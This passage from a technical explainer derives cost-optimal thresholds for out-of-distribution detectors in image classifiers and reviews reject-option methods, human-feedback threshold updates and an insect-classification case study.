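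$$(1-\pi)\,P(S<\tau \mid \text{ID}) + \pi\,C\,P(S\ge\tau \mid \text{OOD})$$

Raising the threshold slightly rejects a few more ID images and a few more OOD images. At the best threshold, the added cost equals the saving. If $f_{\text{ID}}$ and $f_{\text{OOD}}$ are the densities of the two groups' scores, this means

$$\frac{f_{\text{ID}}(\tau)}{f_{\text{OOD}}(\tau)} = \frac{\pi\,C}{1-\pi}$$

In the normal model, with a mean of 0 for OOD scores and $d$ for ID scores, the ratio on the left is $e^{d\tau-d^2/2}$. Solving for $\tau$ gives the best threshold and the share of familiar images that it accepts:

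$$\tau^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{\pi\,C}{1-\pi} \qquad\qquad \text{TPR}^* = \Phi(d-\tau^*)$$

An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to $d=2.33$. The table shows the best operating points for such a detector at a base rate of 1%.

| Cost of accepting an OOD image ($C$) | Best TPR | FPR | ID images rejected, of 9,900 | OOD images accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 79% | 8 | 79 |
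| 10 | 98% | 43% | 157 | 43 |
| 32 | 95% | 25% | 495 | 25 |
| 100 | 88% | 12% | 1,220 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 57% | 1.5% | 4,286 | 1.5 |

A 95% threshold is therefore the best choice only if accepting an OOD image does about 32 times as much harm as rejecting a familiar one. The ratio may be far lower for a photo app that occasionally mislabels a fox, and far higher for a system that identifies edible mushrooms.

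If accepting an OOD image is $C$ times as bad as a false rejection, a 95% threshold can be worse than no detector when $C$ is low. The threshold causes 495 false rejections and accepts 25 of the 100 OOD images, for a total loss of $495+25C$. Accepting everything gives a loss of $100C$, so the detector is worth using at this threshold only if $C$ is greater than about 6.6. If both mistakes are equally bad, the loss is 520 with the detector and 100 without it.

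The ratio that justifies a 95% threshold depends on the base rate and the quality of the detector. For the same detector, it is about 3 when 10% of images are OOD and about 330 when 0.1% are. At an AUROC of 0.99 and a base rate of 1%, a 95% threshold is optimal only at a ratio of 99. Few OOD images score near the threshold in that case, so lowering it lets in few more of them, and it is usually better to reject fewer in-distribution images.

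These figures assume normally distributed scores, and a developer rarely knows $\pi$ or $C$ exactly. A rough estimate can still rule out some thresholds. If $C$ is between 32 and 100 and the base rate is near 1%, the best true positive rate in this model is between 88% and 95%.

### Counting wrong labels as well

The calculation so far counts every accepted ID image as a success, although the classifier mislabels some of them. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) accounts for these mistakes. Its optimal rule for a system that knows the ID and OOD distributions exactly combines two quantities. The risk $r(x)$ is the expected loss from the classifier's label if image $x$ is ID. The ratio $g(x)=p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ measures how much more typical the image is of OOD data than of ID data.

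Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the cost of rejecting an ID image, $\varepsilon_2$ the cost of accepting an OOD image and $\varepsilon_3$ the cost of rejecting one. Rejection can cost something even when it is correct, for example if a person has to examine the image. Accepting $x$ has the lower expected cost when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < \varepsilon_1$$

If the classifier never makes mistakes on ID images, $r(x)$ is zero and the rule depends only on $g(x)$, as in the calculation above. If no OOD images arrive, $\pi$ is zero and only the risk of a wrong label matters.

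Suppose the loss from a wrong label on an ID image is 10, $\varepsilon_1$ is 1, $\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3$ is 50 and the base rate is 1%. An image has a 6% chance of a wrong label if it is ID, and it is equally typical of ID and OOD data, so $g(x)=1$. The first term is 0.6 and the second is about 0.5. Their sum is about 1.1, which exceeds 1, so the system should reject the image. Two separate detectors, one for wrong labels and one for OOD images, would both accept it if each compared only its own term with 1.

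Franc and colleagues acknowledge that developers may struggle to express all these costs in the same unit, so they describe two alternatives. In the first, which does not require the base rate, the developer sets a minimum true positive rate and a maximum false positive rate, and the system minimises the rate of wrong labels among accepted ID images within those limits. The second replaces the limit on the false positive rate with a minimum precision, which requires the base rate. In all three versions, the best score has the form $r(x)+\mu\,g(x)$, and only the weight $\mu$ and the threshold differ.

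An artificial example from 2023 shows how combining $g$ and $r$ can help. The system had to accept at least 70% of ID images and at most 20% of OOD images. The classifier mislabelled 15.7% of the accepted ID images with $g$ alone and 13.3% with the best combination. With $r$ alone, the system could not meet both limits. The AUROC was 0.88 both for $g$ alone and for the combination, so it would not have shown the improvement.

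In practice, the system has to estimate $r$ and $g$. Franc and colleagues propose using two existing scores, one good at finding wrong labels and the other at finding OOD images. The developer still needs OOD images, or an assumption about them, to choose the weight and check that false positives stay within the limit.

Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, use a single network for both tasks and train it without OOD images. For each class, the network learns to separate that class from all the others. The method then combines its logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities for the known classes and one for "none of these":

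$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The extra 1 in the denominator makes the overall level of the logits matter. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.83 and the OOD option gets 0.02. Under an ordinary softmax, logits of −6, −8 and −9 would give the same class probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, but here the OOD option gets 0.997. For an ambiguous image, the model divides the probability among the known classes. No known class has a high probability for either kind of image, so a single threshold on the highest class probability can reject both. Cheng and colleagues report competitive results for classification, OOD detection and the detection of wrong labels. But the training data contain no OOD images, so $p_{\text{OOD}}$ cannot reflect how often such images arrive in use.

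### Updating the threshold with human feedback

People who review rejected images can provide the OOD examples that the developer lacked when setting the threshold. However, rejected images alone do not show how many OOD images the detector accepts. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) therefore has a person label every rejected image and, with a small probability $p$, each accepted image. Each OOD image found among the accepted ones then counts as $1/p$ OOD images in the estimate of the false positive rate.

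The method estimates the false positive rate and calculates an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. It uses this bound to choose the threshold. Unlike the usual 95% rule, which fixes the share of familiar images accepted, this method lets the operator limit the share of OOD images that pass. The share of familiar images accepted then depends on how well the detector separates the two groups. For the normal model with an AUROC of 0.95, limiting the false positive rate to 5% means accepting only 75% of familiar images.

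Learning the false positive rate takes time when OOD images are rare. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, suppose reviewers check all 565 rejected images and 5% of the accepted ones, or about 1,040 images. They find an average of 1.5 of the 30 accepted OOD images, and each counts as 20 because only 5% of accepted images are checked. The resulting estimate has a standard deviation of about 24 around the true value of 30, so one such round of feedback provides little evidence about whether the threshold is right.

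*ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by updating the scoring function as well as the threshold. Its confidence bounds hold at all times simultaneously, which matters because the system repeatedly checks the data and changes its rule. In the paper's experiments, it kept the false positive rate within the limit and accepted more familiar images than the methods it was compared with.

The guarantee depends on correct reviewer labels and a stable mix of images. If the mix changes, *ASAT* suggests detecting the change and restarting the procedure, so that the guarantee applies separately to each stable period. The method concentrates on new classes, and *ASAT* leaves changes such as noise and lower resolution to future work, although these can cause many of the false rejections in use.

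### An insect classifier

In *Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification*, Saadati, Balu and colleagues (2023) report an operating point for a classifier of 142 insect species important to North American agriculture. They used two million photographs and compared the MSP, the Mahalanobis score and the energy score. The energy score with a large convolutional network performed best, with an AUROC of 0.72.

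This detector used an energy score of 31.0 as its threshold instead of a 95% threshold. The score was chosen for the best balance between a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate. With it, the detector accepted 69% of the known insects and 31% of the OOD images. Under the normal model, the detector's AUROC of 0.72 suggests that a 95% threshold would have accepted nearly 80% of the OOD images.

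If 1% of 10,000 photographs were OOD, the chosen threshold would reject about 3,070 known insects and 69 OOD images, so about 2% of rejections would be correct. Giving the two error rates equal weight at this base rate means treating an accepted OOD image as 99 times as bad as a rejected known insect. That ratio might be reasonable in a case Saadati and colleagues mention, where the classifier mistakes an invasive species for a harmless one. For a farmer who wants to identify a common pest, losing almost a third of the answers may be unacceptable.

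The acceptance rate could also differ widely between species. The photographs come from iNaturalist, which has fewer than 100 images of some insects and more than 100,000 of others. Saadati and colleagues found that differences in class size affected the Mahalanobis score but not the energy score or the MSP. They measured this for all species together, so a rare beetle could still have a much lower acceptance rate than a monarch butterfly.
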